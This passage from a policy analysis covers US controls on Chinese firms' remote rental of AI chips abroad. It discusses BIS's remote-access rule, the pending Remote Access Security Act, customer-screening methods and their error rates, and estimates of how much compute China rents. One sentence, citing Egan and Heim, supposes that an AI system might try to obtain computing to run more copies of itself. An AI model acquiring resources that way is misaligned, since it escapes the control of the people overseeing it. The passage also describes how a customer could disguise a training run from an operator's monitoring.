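A firm just under the threshold could match GPT-3's training in 12 days but would need four years to match Llama 3.1's, based on the figures in OpenAI's and Meta's papers on those models. In those 12 days, the firm could probably train a much better model than GPT-3, because developers have since learned to get more from the same number of operations. Even so, a Chinese developer could not keep up with the leading laboratories on a cluster of this size. The threshold leaves room for research and specialised models, and seems well placed for a rule aimed at frontier training.

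BIS also wants to restrict the running of advanced models, but the threshold is more generous for that use. A model with 70 billion parameters needs about 140 billion operations to produce each token, which is roughly a short word or part of one. At 10 per cent of its top speed, the cluster can produce more than 500,000 tokens per second, enough for a sizeable online service. A firm might also rent 700 chips from each of four unrelated operators, which would give it 2,800 chips for serving its users while each operator stayed within the limit. It would struggle to use them all for one training run, though, and if it connected the sites itself, BIS might decide that they were linked.

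Because TPP ignores time, the threshold can cover a small job and exclude a large one. If a Chinese firm rented 1,000 H100s for one week, it could do about 2.4 × 10²³ operations, and the cloud operator would need a licence. If the firm rented 750 for a year, it could do almost 40 times as much, and the operator would not need a licence. A limit on total operations would better match BIS's concern, but an operator can check the number of chips before a job starts and can count operations only as the job runs.

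### Where the rule stops

Because § 744.24 depends on whether hardware is moved or put to a new use, the same rental can need a licence in one data centre but not in another. In each case below, an operator rents H100s to a Chinese company that wants to train a model, unless the table gives another purpose.

| Situation | Does the operator or its supplier need a licence under § 744.24? |
|---|---|
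| An operator in Japan orders 1,000 chips for the customer | Yes, before the chips are sent |
| It rents the customer only 600 chips | No, since they come to about 9.5 million TPP |
| It bought 1,000 chips in 2024 and first rents them to the customer in December 2026 | Yes, because their use has changed |
| It has rented the customer 1,000 chips since 2025 | Yes, by 17 February 2027, though the legal basis is open to argument |
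| It rents the customer 1,000 chips solely for a recommender system | No, but reporting requirements apply |
| An American operator rents the customer 1,000 chips in Virginia | Apparently not |

BIS's wording does not settle the Virginia case. Its summary of the rule refers to "overseas data centers", while its longer explanation refers to data centres "wherever located", which seems to include Virginia. But a chip that a company buys and installs in the United States hasn't been exported, reexported or transferred within a foreign country, so the licence requirement doesn't apply to it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* supports this reading, since it describes foreign access to computing hosted in the United States as something a pending bill would bring under export control.

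A Chinese firm could thus lose access to machines in Japan and still be free under this section to rent the same kind in Virginia. The US government might somewhat prefer this, because it has more power over an operator at home. But it would be awkward to ask other coalition members to turn away customers whom American companies could still accept.

BIS's authority is harder to establish over chips that operators installed before the rule. BIS can point to a change of use when an operator takes on a new Chinese customer, but if the customer was already there, the chips haven't moved and their use hasn't changed. The provision with the 90-day deadline seems designed for this situation, since it threatens to withhold future chips, over which BIS has clear authority. Like the chip sellers' warnings to neoclouds, this threat works mainly on operators that want to grow.

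Morrison Foerster warns that the rule also contains "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier deployments that gave D:5 companies remote access. The obvious defence for an operator accused of breaking the law in 2025 would be that BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing capacity was not subject to its regulations, and had not publicly replaced that position before the operator signed its contract. BIS might answer that the 2023 requirement covered chips "destined for" a company with a Chinese parent, and that chips bought specifically for a Chinese tenant were in effect destined for that tenant. BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls".

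The operator's argument looks stronger. If existing law already required a licence for these arrangements, BIS would hardly have needed a new section to require one. Wiley Rein likewise concludes that the rule materially narrows the old position on cloud services without entirely overturning it. The dispute could determine whether operators face penalties for contracts they thought were legal.

BIS can also pressure foreign companies and governments. It says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or tighter chip licensing. It may also add foreign companies that take part in evasion to its Entity List, which would restrict their access to American goods. A coalition could reach the same operators with less friction if each host state required data centres on its territory to refuse the same customers. Such a law would regulate the service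 itself, so it would apply regardless of when the chips arrived or who made them.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has been working on a more direct solution, the Remote Access Security Act, which would amend the Export Control Reform Act to give BIS clear authority over remote access to controlled items. BIS could then regulate rentals, including those from data centres in the United States and those on chips installed years ago, without waiting for someone to move a chip or change its use. It would still have to write a rule deciding which customers and how much computing to cover.

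Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the House version, H.R. 2683, in 2025. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. The Senate version, S. 3519, also has support from both parties. *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (Wise, 2026) lists its sponsors and cosponsors as the Republicans David McCormick and Tom Cotton and the Democrats Ron Wyden and Chris Coons. When the remote-access rule came out in mid-November, only the House had passed the bill.

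The two versions differ mainly in which cloud services they cover. The Senate text covers only infrastructure as a service (IaaS). The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, objects in its paper *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that a customer could train the same model on a managed platform, where the provider also maintains the software environment, and recommends adding platform services to the bill. This seems right, because the bill is meant to control computing power, and a customer can get just as much of it on a managed platform.

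The House text appears to go further and cover finished software that people use over the internet, which would let BIS control access to AI models as well as to machines. IAPS describes a recent case where the government had to use less suitable powers. The Commerce Secretary informed the AI company Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence to export two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to foreign nationals anywhere. The letter referred to sending or taking a model out of the country, and IAPS found it unclear whether that included using one remotely. Anthropic shut off access anyway. A domestic company may comply with a doubtful order because it must keep dealing with the government that issued it, but a foreign operator has less reason to. IAPS sees value in a clear law but warns that a very broad bill could give the executive branch sweeping power over ordinary software services.

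The bill and the new rule also define customers differently. The Senate version covers the governments of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, entities located or headquartered in those countries, and persons subject to their jurisdiction. It also covers Hong Kong and Macau. The bill would therefore cover the French company's office in Shanghai, though § 744.24 apparently does not. Section 744.24 plainly covers a Singaporean subsidiary with a Chinese parent, but the bill might not, depending on how BIS and the courts interpret "subject to the jurisdiction". Since foreign subsidiaries are an easy way to rent compute, Congress should add the ultimate-parent test to the bill.

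### The case for the rule, and the objections

The main argument for the rule is that it makes little sense to restrict a chip because of what people can compute with it, then let them do the same computing over a network. Lawler told Congress that cloud access gave China "a real tool to sidestep" US restrictions. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lists the military and intelligence uses it is concerned about, including weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council and presents the rule as bringing remote access into line with controls on shipments.

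IAPS cites reports that China may rent the equivalent of 670,000 H100s, and calculates that this would raise China's total access to advanced AI compute by about 60 per cent. Rented chips would then make up about three eighths of the new total. The Institute for Progress, another think tank, forecast a similar share. According to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026), it expected overseas rentals to provide nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027, compared with 7 per cent from smuggled chips. Both figures are estimates, and companies in this business have reason to be discreet. But if the figures are roughly right, a coalition that controlled only the sale of chips would leave open a much larger channel than smuggling.

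The objections concern cost and workability more than the aim. The American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls*, written about the Remote Access Security Act when it was first introduced, accepts that such a law would probably hinder adversaries' military and AI development, but expects it to limit AI innovation in the United States too. It would most likely do so by reducing revenue, since cloud companies and chip designers use income from foreign customers to pay for research. While chips are scarce, however, other customers should make up most of the lost revenue.

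Lawyers who advise the industry have focused on the details. Before BIS has answered any public comments, operators must decide whether their sites are linked and whether to separate some customers' machines from others. Wise expects cloud arrangements with foreign users to need more customer checks and more documentation for each transaction. A large provider can spread that expense over many customers, but a small one may turn away anyone with a connection to China. The rule would then exclude more people than BIS intended, including tenants far below the threshold.

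Restricting remote access is also in tension with BIS's January 2026 decision to relax its licensing policy for sales of some advanced chips to China. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that selling China one of these chips, NVIDIA's H200, increases the supply of high-end chips there and China's ability to build better frontier models. Renting leaves more control than selling, so a government that approves sales while restricting rentals has its priorities backwards. The two policies would be more consistent if BIS readily licensed rentals it could monitor and approved few sales, which case-by-case review allows but doesn't require.

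### China's response

Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (2026) reports that the Trump administration issued the rule on 16 November, as the president set off to meet President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. The next day, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the restrictions "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). "Long-arm jurisdiction" here means that the United States is applying its law to conduct in other countries, which is a fair description. A Japanese operator and its Chinese tenant may have no American partner, and the rule reaches them only because of the technology in the chips. Governments that might join a coalition could share this objection even if they agree with the rule's aim.

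The Commerce Ministry went further and threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). In June, days after BIS confirmed the 2023 requirement, a ministry spokesperson had criticised an American move to close "regulatory loopholes" in the chip industry but had not threatened to retaliate, as Global Times reported in *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026).

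So far China has held back. On 24 November, three days before its suspension of export curbs on gallium, germanium and antimony was due to end, it extended the suspension. These minerals are used in chips and military equipment. The Straits Times notes that letting the suspension lapse would have allowed China to retaliate without announcing anything new. China produces 99 per cent of the world's primary low-purity gallium, so the threat is serious for countries that make chips. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the Commerce Ministry, said China was being patient while Washington decided what to do, and that China's response would depend on how much the measures hurt Chinese companies.

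The extended suspension expires on 10 January 2027, along with other parts of the US–China trade truce. China will therefore have to decide on renewal more than a month before the licensing deadline for existing data centres, and possibly before it knows how many Chinese customers BIS will let those data centres keep.

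## Finding out who the customer is

The US remote-access rule depends on where a customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters, which an operator can't learn from a log-in page. Suppose a company in Singapore asks to rent 1,000 H100s for 90 days. The operator has to find out whether the company is who it claims to be, who owns it or stands to benefit from the rental, and what it will run on the machines. Answering one of these questions can leave the others open, because the company may be genuine but belong to a Chinese group, or have no Chinese owners but be renting the chips for a Chinese firm.

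### Identity, ownership and benefit

Operators already hold a lot of identity information about their customers. Heim and colleagues list names, billing addresses, government-issued documents, bank and tax details, and the time, place and device language of each log-in. They consider identity checks feasible for customers who rent at large scale, but warn that customers can fake much of this information. The IP address used to log in, for example, may belong to a relay service in another country. A customer can also pay a real company to open the account in its name.

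Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, raise the possibility that an AI system might try to obtain machines to run more copies of itself. They want operators to make sure that a legitimate legal entity is behind the account.

Ownership is harder to check because the operator has to rely on company registers and on what the customer declares, and some countries' registers do not name shareholders. The Singaporean company might belong to a holding company in a third country, which belongs to a group in Shenzhen. The operator would then have to trace two links through two legal systems. A firm that benefits without owning any of the tenant is even harder to identify, because its agreement with the tenant is a private contract. The best clues are then commercial, and the operator should ask for an explanation if a tenant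 with a $4.32 million rental has ten employees or if somebody else pays the bill.

### The US proposal of January 2024

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring American providers of infrastructure as a service to verify the identity of their foreign customers. The rule would implement two executive orders. President Trump's Executive Order 13984 of 19 January 2021 called for the identity checks, and President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 added duties concerning foreign resellers and large AI training runs.

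The original concern was hacking. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) explains that attackers rented American machines, used them and quickly moved to others, which made the attackers hard to track. Some rented through foreign resellers that might not have recorded their identities. The proposal was therefore mainly meant to create records for investigators, and it would not have excluded customers because of their nationality.

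The proposed rule reproduced in AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* would require each provider to keep a written customer identification programme. Before opening an account for a foreign customer, the provider would collect the customer's name, address, contact details, source of payment and beneficial owners, and verify their identity with documents or by other means. It would also record the network addresses the customer logged in from. If the provider could not verify a customer, it might refuse the account or restrict it while the checks continued. It would keep the records for at least two years after the account closed or the customer last used it.

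The proposal defines a beneficial owner as an individual who has substantial control over the customer or holds at least 25 per cent of it. This definition works for finding a criminal behind a shell company but can miss a large corporate parent. If the group in Shenzhen is listed on a stock exchange and its largest shareholder has 12 per cent, its Singaporean subsidiary has no individual owner with 25 per cent to declare. The subsidiary would truthfully give Singapore as both its place of business and its country of incorporation. The provider would learn of the Chinese connection only if it identified someone at the parent as having substantial control. A coalition that excludes customers by ultimate parent should ask for the parent's name.

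Providers would also have to ensure that their foreign resellers ran similar programmes, and to report to the department when a foreign customer, direct or through a reseller, used their machines to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The department was to decide which models counted. Until it did, Executive Order 14110 set a provisional threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The customer with 1,000 H100s performs about 3 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days, so it would need about eight years to reach that threshold. The reporting duty would therefore not have covered many customers large enough to come under the 2026 remote-access rule.

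The proposal has not become law, according to AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policy documents. On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, the original basis for the training reports and the duties concerning resellers. That day he left in place his own 2021 order, the basis for the identity checks.

### Due diligence and voluntary reports

Under the remote-access rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security requires data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, which includes looking for any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in a D:5 country or Macau. This search is wider than the test for a licence. Suppose a Chinese investor holds 30 per cent of a French developer and a French company holds the rest. The operator should find out about the Chinese stake,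 but it would not need a licence, because the ultimate parent is French. The information is useful because the investor might later buy a majority or have an agreement to use some of the machines.

The 2024 proposal would have covered foreign customers of every size, but only at American providers and their resellers. The remote-access rule also covers a Japanese operator with controlled chips, but requires a licence only for large volumes of computing. Morrison Foerster advises operators to assess promptly how the rule affects their due diligence and contracts. A sensible contract would require the tenant to name its parent and subtenants and to report any changes. The operator would still depend on the tenant's honesty, but could close the account without a dispute if it discovered a lie.

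Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and John Moolenaar, a Republican, introduced another proposal, the Cloud Security Act, on 26 June 2026. Press accounts differ on what it would do. According to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026), it would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar's bipartisan bill would protect U.S. export controls for AI chips* (2026) describes a stricter bill that would require American cloud companies to find out whether specified foreign entities are using data centres in the United States to train AI models.

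Both accounts could be right if the bill makes checking compulsory and reporting optional. That would be odd, because a provider could identify a suspicious customer and then keep quiet. Voluntary reporting still has some value. Gottheimer said the bill would give companies "legal clarity", and a provider that worries about breaching a customer's confidentiality may otherwise report nothing. But voluntary reporting is least likely to work with operators that depend on suspicious customers for their income.

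### Measuring use without reading the data

An operator can learn a lot about a job without looking at the customer's code. Heim and colleagues compare the kinds of data operators can collect and how easily a customer could falsify them.

| Data | What the operator can learn | Can the customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips and hours rented | The most computing the customer could have done | Hardly at all |
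| Power use and traffic between machines | Whether the machines are working together on one job | Partly, but probably at some cost in speed |
| Activity of each chip and its memory | How much of the chip's capacity the job uses | Partly, but probably at some cost in speed |
| Code and training data | Which model the customer is training, and on what | Operators normally cannot inspect these |

Compute accounting means estimating how many operations a customer has used, starting from the bill. At the H100's top dense speed in 16-bit arithmetic, the customer's 2.16 million chip-hours allow at most 7.7 × 10²⁴ operations. If records of chip activity show that the job reached 40 per cent of that speed, the estimate falls to about 3.1 × 10²⁴. The maximum doubles if the customer uses 8-bit arithmetic, so a cautious operator would start from the higher figure. Even that figure is below 10²⁶ operations,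 so the bill alone is enough to establish that the customer stayed below that level.

Egan and Heim propose setting the threshold for customer checks in total operations, because operators can calculate them from billing records. They also propose that the government regularly revise the threshold, since developers keep finding ways to train models with less computing.

Workload classification means working out what kind of job a customer is running. A large training run keeps chips steadily busy and creates heavy traffic between machines, whereas the activity of chips serving a finished model rises and falls with users' requests, and they exchange little data. In 2024 Heim and colleagues judged that operators could probably recognise both kinds of job at large scale, but considered evasion an unsolved problem.

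Evasion may not cost very much. If the customer disguises its training run with pauses and pointless traffic, and this slows the work by 20 per cent, the run takes 112.5 days instead of 90. That adds $1.08 million to the rent, a quarter of the original bill, and a determined developer might well pay it. But because the disguise increases the bill, the operator can still see that the customer is very large and ask what the machines are doing.

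Classification is less useful for telling similar jobs apart, such as training a language model and training a recommender system, which the remote-access rule exempts. To distinguish them, operators would have to see the customer's code or data, but Heim and colleagues hope that confidential computing will eventually help. Confidential computing runs software in a sealed part of the processor, which can produce a signed record of what it ran. The customer could then prove certain facts about a job without revealing its data.

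None of these measurements helps with ownership, because a chip behaves in the same way whoever pays for it.

### Twenty barred customers among 10,000

Most customers of a large cloud company are allowed to use its services, so even an accurate check for barred customers produces mostly false alarms. Suppose an operator has 10,000 customers, of whom 20 are barred, and its check catches 95 per cent of the barred customers but wrongly flags 2 per cent of the others. The check flags 19 barred customers and about 200 legitimate ones, so fewer than one in eleven of its flags are correct.

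If staff spend ten hours on each flag, they need about 2,190 hours, or 115 hours for each barred customer they find. A large cloud company has enough staff for that. The greater harm may be to the 200 legitimate customers who are flagged, especially if the operator suspends accounts before investigating. Many of them would probably be firms with innocent links to the excluded country.

The operator could instead check only its largest customers, which Egan and Heim propose as a way to spare developers who are not working on frontier models. If 200 customers rent enough chips to count as large, the result depends on how many of the barred customers are among those 200.

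| Customers checked | Barred customers among them | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct | Barred customers missed in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 20 | 19 | About 200 | 9% | 1 |
| The 200 largest | 15 | About 14 | About 4 | 79% | About 6 |
| The 200 largest | 2 | About 2 | About 4 | 32% | About 18 |

False alarms fall from about 200 to four because the operator checks fewer people. The flags become more reliable only if barred customers are more common among large tenants than among small ones. If they were equally rare in both groups, only about 9 per cent of flags would be correct, as before. It is reasonable to expect barred customers who want to train frontier models to be large tenants, since nobody can do that with a handful of chips. There is no such reason to expect this of customers who want computing power for hacking or small military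 models, and a size limit would let most of them through unchecked.

A size limit also encourages barred customers to split a large rental into several small ones. An operator may detect this from common payment details or heavy traffic between the accounts, but if the customer uses several operators, none of them sees the total. Egan and Heim therefore want operators to work together, and ask the US government to explain what information competitors may share without breaking antitrust law.

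An operator can also reduce false alarms by checking flagged customers again with a different method. If the second check has the same error rates as the first and its mistakes are unrelated, about 18 barred customers and four legitimate ones remain flagged, so 82 per cent of the remaining flags are correct. The mistakes will be less closely related if the operator follows an ownership check by examining payments and usage than if it examines the same documents twice.

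The operator can also make false alarms less harmful. Heim and colleagues suggest limiting a suspicious job while someone investigates, much as financial companies temporarily flag a transaction for review. A legitimate customer might then lose a few days' work but would keep its account.

### Cost, privacy and customers who leave

The Commerce Department received 21 comments when it first asked for views on the identity checks in 2021. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, commenters said that providers had no uniform practice for identifying customers and normally asked for an email address and a means of payment. Most expected new duties to burden providers and worried about the cost. The department accepted that some providers would have to spend money. It proposed to let providers adapt their programmes to their size and risks, and to exempt those that followed good security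 practices.

This is a reasonable answer for large companies, which already have staff for such work. A small operator with a single very large tenant would still need someone who could trace foreign ownership. A coalition could reduce that work by running a shared service that checks each company once and lets every member's operators rely on the result, although a mistaken approval would then admit the customer everywhere.

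Commenters wanted the checks to be consistent with European and Californian data-protection law. The department replied that those laws either did not protect the information in question or allowed exceptions. European governments might not accept an American agency's interpretation of European law. The proposal also required providers to restrict access to the records, for instance through encryption.

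Heim and colleagues point out that operators already collect most of the necessary information and can measure a job without opening the customer's files. This is a good answer to worries about usage data, though they concede that very detailed measurements might reveal something about the customer's data. It is a weaker answer to worries about identity, because ownership checks require names and personal documents. In a coalition, companies would also worry about records of who is training what, and on how many chips, because these would be valuable to competitors in other member states. Members would therefore do well to share the result of a check without the underlying records.

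Some commenters doubted that checks would work at all, since skilled attackers know how to avoid them. This objection is stronger for hacking, which may need only a few machines for a short time, than for frontier training. A customer who needs thousands of chips for months has to keep up a false identity for longer, under closer attention, and with much larger payments to explain.

Others warned that the proposal's powers to restrict accounts would drive foreign customers to providers outside the United States. Egan and Heim take this risk seriously and want other countries to adopt consistent standards. If every operator in the coalition asked the same questions, a customer that did not want to answer them would have to stop using the coalition's machines. That is the intended result for barred customers. But if a legitimate customer leaves to protect its privacy, members lose revenue without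 gaining any security.

### One lax member

A customer can rent compute over a network from any member state, so it can choose the one with the weakest checks. Suppose a coalition has ten members, and operators in nine of them catch 95 per cent of barred applicants while operators in the tenth catch only half. The average catch rate is 90.5 per cent, but a barred customer that knows where to apply has a 50 per cent chance of getting in at the first attempt, however strict the checks are in the other nine.

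Even if no member is lax, an ineligible customer may get in by applying repeatedly. If all ten states catch 95 per cent of ineligible applicants and their mistakes are independent, a customer that applies once in each has a 40 per cent chance of being accepted by at least one. Members could prevent much of this by telling one another whom they have refused, although a refused customer may return under a new name.

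A member may also have a financial reason to be lax. Suppose admitting the customer with 1,000 chips does $20 million of harm to the coalition, spread evenly over its ten members. The lax state bears $2 million of that, while an operator on its territory collects $4.32 million in rent. The temptation is greatest when a state has just built more data centres than its legitimate customers can fill.

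The 2024 proposal would have made American providers answerable for their foreign resellers, giving them a reason to drop those with weak screening. It would also have let the Commerce Secretary restrict accounts for people in a country where many resellers or customers used American cloud services for cyberattacks. A coalition could apply similar measures to its own members, perhaps by suspending a state's right to serve foreign customers until its screening improved. Suspension would be a more credible threat than expulsion because it is milder.

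The remote-access rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau of Industry and Security sees a higher risk that chips will be diverted to someone other than the approved user. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. An American operator in Singapore can therefore receive chips without a licence, while a Singaporean competitor needs one. This difference in treatment may be prudent, but it would be hard to defend in a coalition that included Singapore.

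## What excluded countries can still obtain

A firm that a coalition turns away loses only the difference in value between the coalition's machines and the firm's best substitute. If access to the coalition's machines is worth 100 a year to the firm, after rent, and the best substitute is worth 80, the firm loses 20 a year, however good the screening is.

If access is worth *V* to a firm in an excluded country, the substitute is worth *S*, and the coalition keeps the firm out a share *q* of the time, the firm loses *q*(*V* − *S*) on average. This is less than *V* − *S* because screening is imperfect.

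| Value of access | Value of the substitute | Share of the time the firm is kept out | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 100% | 20 |
| 100 | 80 | 95% | 19 |
| 100 | 20 | 60% | 48 |

A leaky ban with poor substitutes hurts the firm more than twice as much as a nearly complete ban with good ones. Tightening the screening from 95 to 100 per cent gains the coalition only 1 in this example, so past a certain point it would do better to focus on the substitutes.

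A state deciding whether to join makes the same comparison. If it would lose 25 by joining, perhaps in trade with a country that the coalition excludes, a benefit of 20 won't be enough.

China is the best-documented case of exclusion. Until November 2026, one of its main substitutes was renting American chips in data centres owned by others.

### Rentals before the 2026 rule

In November 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, was using about 2,300 NVIDIA Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, in an Indonesian data centre. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*, a Jakarta company operated the machines, and INF Tech was not on the US Entity List.

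Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, plays down the case because 2,300 chips are enough to adapt a frontier model but far too few to train a new one. That may be right for the frontier of 2026, but in 90 days the cluster could perform nearly half the operations Meta used for its largest Llama 3.1 model. A Blackwell chip does the work of about 2.5 H100s, so the total would be about 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations at 40 per cent utilisation. The cluster is also more than seven times the size at which the new US rule requires a licence.

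The largest Chinese companies made bigger deals. Tan reports that in December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, a Blackwell model. In March 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* described a plan by TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, and the cloud operator Aolani to install about 36,000 B200s in Malaysia. The hardware could cost more than $2.5 billion, according to Reuters' *ByteDance Got Around Block on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026).

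Much of that was still a plan. Aolani said it was operating hardware worth about $100 million, or 4 per cent of the projected cost, according to w.media's *ByteDance deploys 36,000 Nvidea B200 chips worth US$ 2.5 billion in Malaysia* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator* reports that Aolani had already been leasing H100 servers to ByteDance since February 2025, and that NVIDIA considered the new deal consistent with US export controls.

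Chinese firms rented more compute abroad as chips became harder to buy. Techzine's *Chinese tech companies train AI models in foreign data centers* relays a *Financial Times* report that they had steadily moved more training offshore since April 2025, when the United States restricted sales of the H20, a chip NVIDIA designed for China.

The case of Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, is more contested. On 22 July 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, alleged that Moonshot had trained on a cluster of NVIDIA chips in Thailand to get round US controls. Caijing's *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, an August 2026 article on the growing risks of renting computing power in Southeast Asia, quotes a reply from Lin Jian, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson. Lin credited China's progress to self-reliance and cooperation and objected to politicising technology,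 but in the quoted remarks he neither confirmed nor denied that Moonshot had used the cluster.

Even if Kratsios was right about the cluster, the rental alone would probably not have broken the law at the time. Caijing notes, however, that a firm on the Entity List needed a licence and that a customer that lied about its owners could face penalties.

Some Chinese companies tried to secure overseas capacity before the law changed. Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026) summarises a Reuters story of 12 November, based on three unnamed people, which said the companies had asked overseas data centres about reserving machines. A week later the rule was in force. Alibaba then warned that the rule could affect some of its overseas data-centre plans, according to *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026). Faisal's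 *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that four loans worth $7.8 billion, all for projects serving Chinese firms, faced delays or extra reviews. No lender had reportedly cancelled a deal, so the rule has so far slowed this supply without clearly ending it.

### The Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed International, a Singapore company under US criminal investigation, is accused of selling Chinese companies remote access to American chips and of diverting chips to China. Only the diversion would have been a crime at the time. ABC News reported the remote access as fact, but *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) describes it as a suspicion.

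No court has found that Megaspeed diverted any chips. The company says it cooperated with American inspections and takes export law seriously. It has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips and check its compliance, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026).

In late November, without waiting for a verdict, BIS put Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on the Entity List. BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies are or will become involved in diverting chips, but did not say any diversion had occurred, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026). Suppliers now need a licence to send the seven companies anything covered by US export law, and BIS will presume against granting one.

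The listing shows how a coalition could act against an operator on suspicion alone, which is fast but may punish an innocent company.

### How much of China's compute was rented

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from April 2026, gives the most detailed estimate of how much compute Chinese firms rented. It converts each chip into H100 equivalents by comparing peak speeds in 8-bit arithmetic.

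| Source of China's compute | Central estimate, in H100 equivalents | Range | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 | 36% |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 | 32% |
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled foreign chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 | 16% |

ChinaTalk estimated rentals by assigning a range of sizes to each known or reported project, adding a multiplier for undiscovered ones, and drawing values from these ranges many times. The result is sensitive to a few guesses, above all the size of a cluster that ByteDance uses with the American company Oracle in Johor, Malaysia. If the other rows are right, rentals made up between a quarter and half of the total.

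A second ChinaTalk article added up the computing that China's AI industry appeared to need and also arrived at about 2.8 million H100 equivalents. That supports the total but gives little evidence of how much of it was rented. *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, provides a better check on the part that was not rented. It estimates from customs records that about 10 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in China. ChinaTalk's figures without rentals come to about 9 per cent of the 20 million H100 equivalents sold worldwide.

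IAPS's estimate of 670,000 H100 equivalents may be too low. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, treats it as a lower bound and puts the upper bound at about 9 million. The upper bound is roughly the capacity American cloud companies have left after serving American AI laboratories, so it is the most China could be renting rather than an estimate of what it does rent. ChinaTalk's figure of about one million is the best central estimate, and as a share of China's total compute it is close to what IAPS's figures imply.

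ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese firms can use the rented pool for large-scale training, because of delays over long distances. The delays are a good reason why firms can't join clusters in several countries into one, but they don't prevent training inside a single overseas cluster, where the chips are close together and only the customer is far away. Several data-centre professionals told Caijing that many Chinese firms now train models abroad this way and run the finished models at home.

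By this count, China would keep nearly two thirds of its compute if every rental ended tomorrow. It would probably lose more than a third of its frontier training capacity, though, because the rented chips are newer and several of the clusters are large.

### Chinese chips and licensed American ones

ChinaTalk counts about 600,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910B chips and 650,000 of the newer 910C, which together supply 78 per cent of Chinese-made AI compute. A 910C has about three quarters of the peak speed of an H100, and a 910B has about a third. Their speed in practice is uncertain, because peak speed doesn't account for memory and software, and there has been little independent testing.

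The supply is also short. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit*, written after a 2026 tour of Chinese AI companies, reports that a lack of compute is holding them back. It cites an estimate that OpenAI alone has about as much compute as the whole Chinese industry. The compute a large Chinese developer can get outside the coalition is therefore still well below what the best-supplied American companies have.

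Licensed American chips could narrow that gap. The January 2026 policy allows case-by-case review of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth. NVIDIA's H200 qualifies for this review, but its Blackwell chips do not. An H200 calculates as fast as an H100 and has more memory. The same month, China approved imports of more than 400,000 H200s for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, according to the news site The Decoder. If all of them arrived, they would replace about two fifths of the compute that China was renting.

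It is unclear how many H200 chips China has received. In April ChinaTalk left pending H200 orders out of its count because they were unconfirmed and seemed to be in "regulatory limbo". In May Tan described Beijing's response to the American offer as lukewarm and reported that China was considering its own limits on chip imports. What an excluded country can obtain therefore depends partly on its own government, which may reject good foreign chips to protect domestic producers.

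The January policy was also hard to reconcile with any effort to keep control of chips through where they are located. The Bureau of Industry and Security kept a presumption of denial for Chinese-owned companies outside China, so ByteDance had a better chance of getting H200s for a data centre in Beijing than for one of its own in Malaysia, where a friendly host state might have inspected the site.

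### Open-weight models

A state that wants to use AI may not need to train its own model. Some developers publish their models' weights, the learned parameters, so that anyone can download and run these open-weight models without paying to train them.

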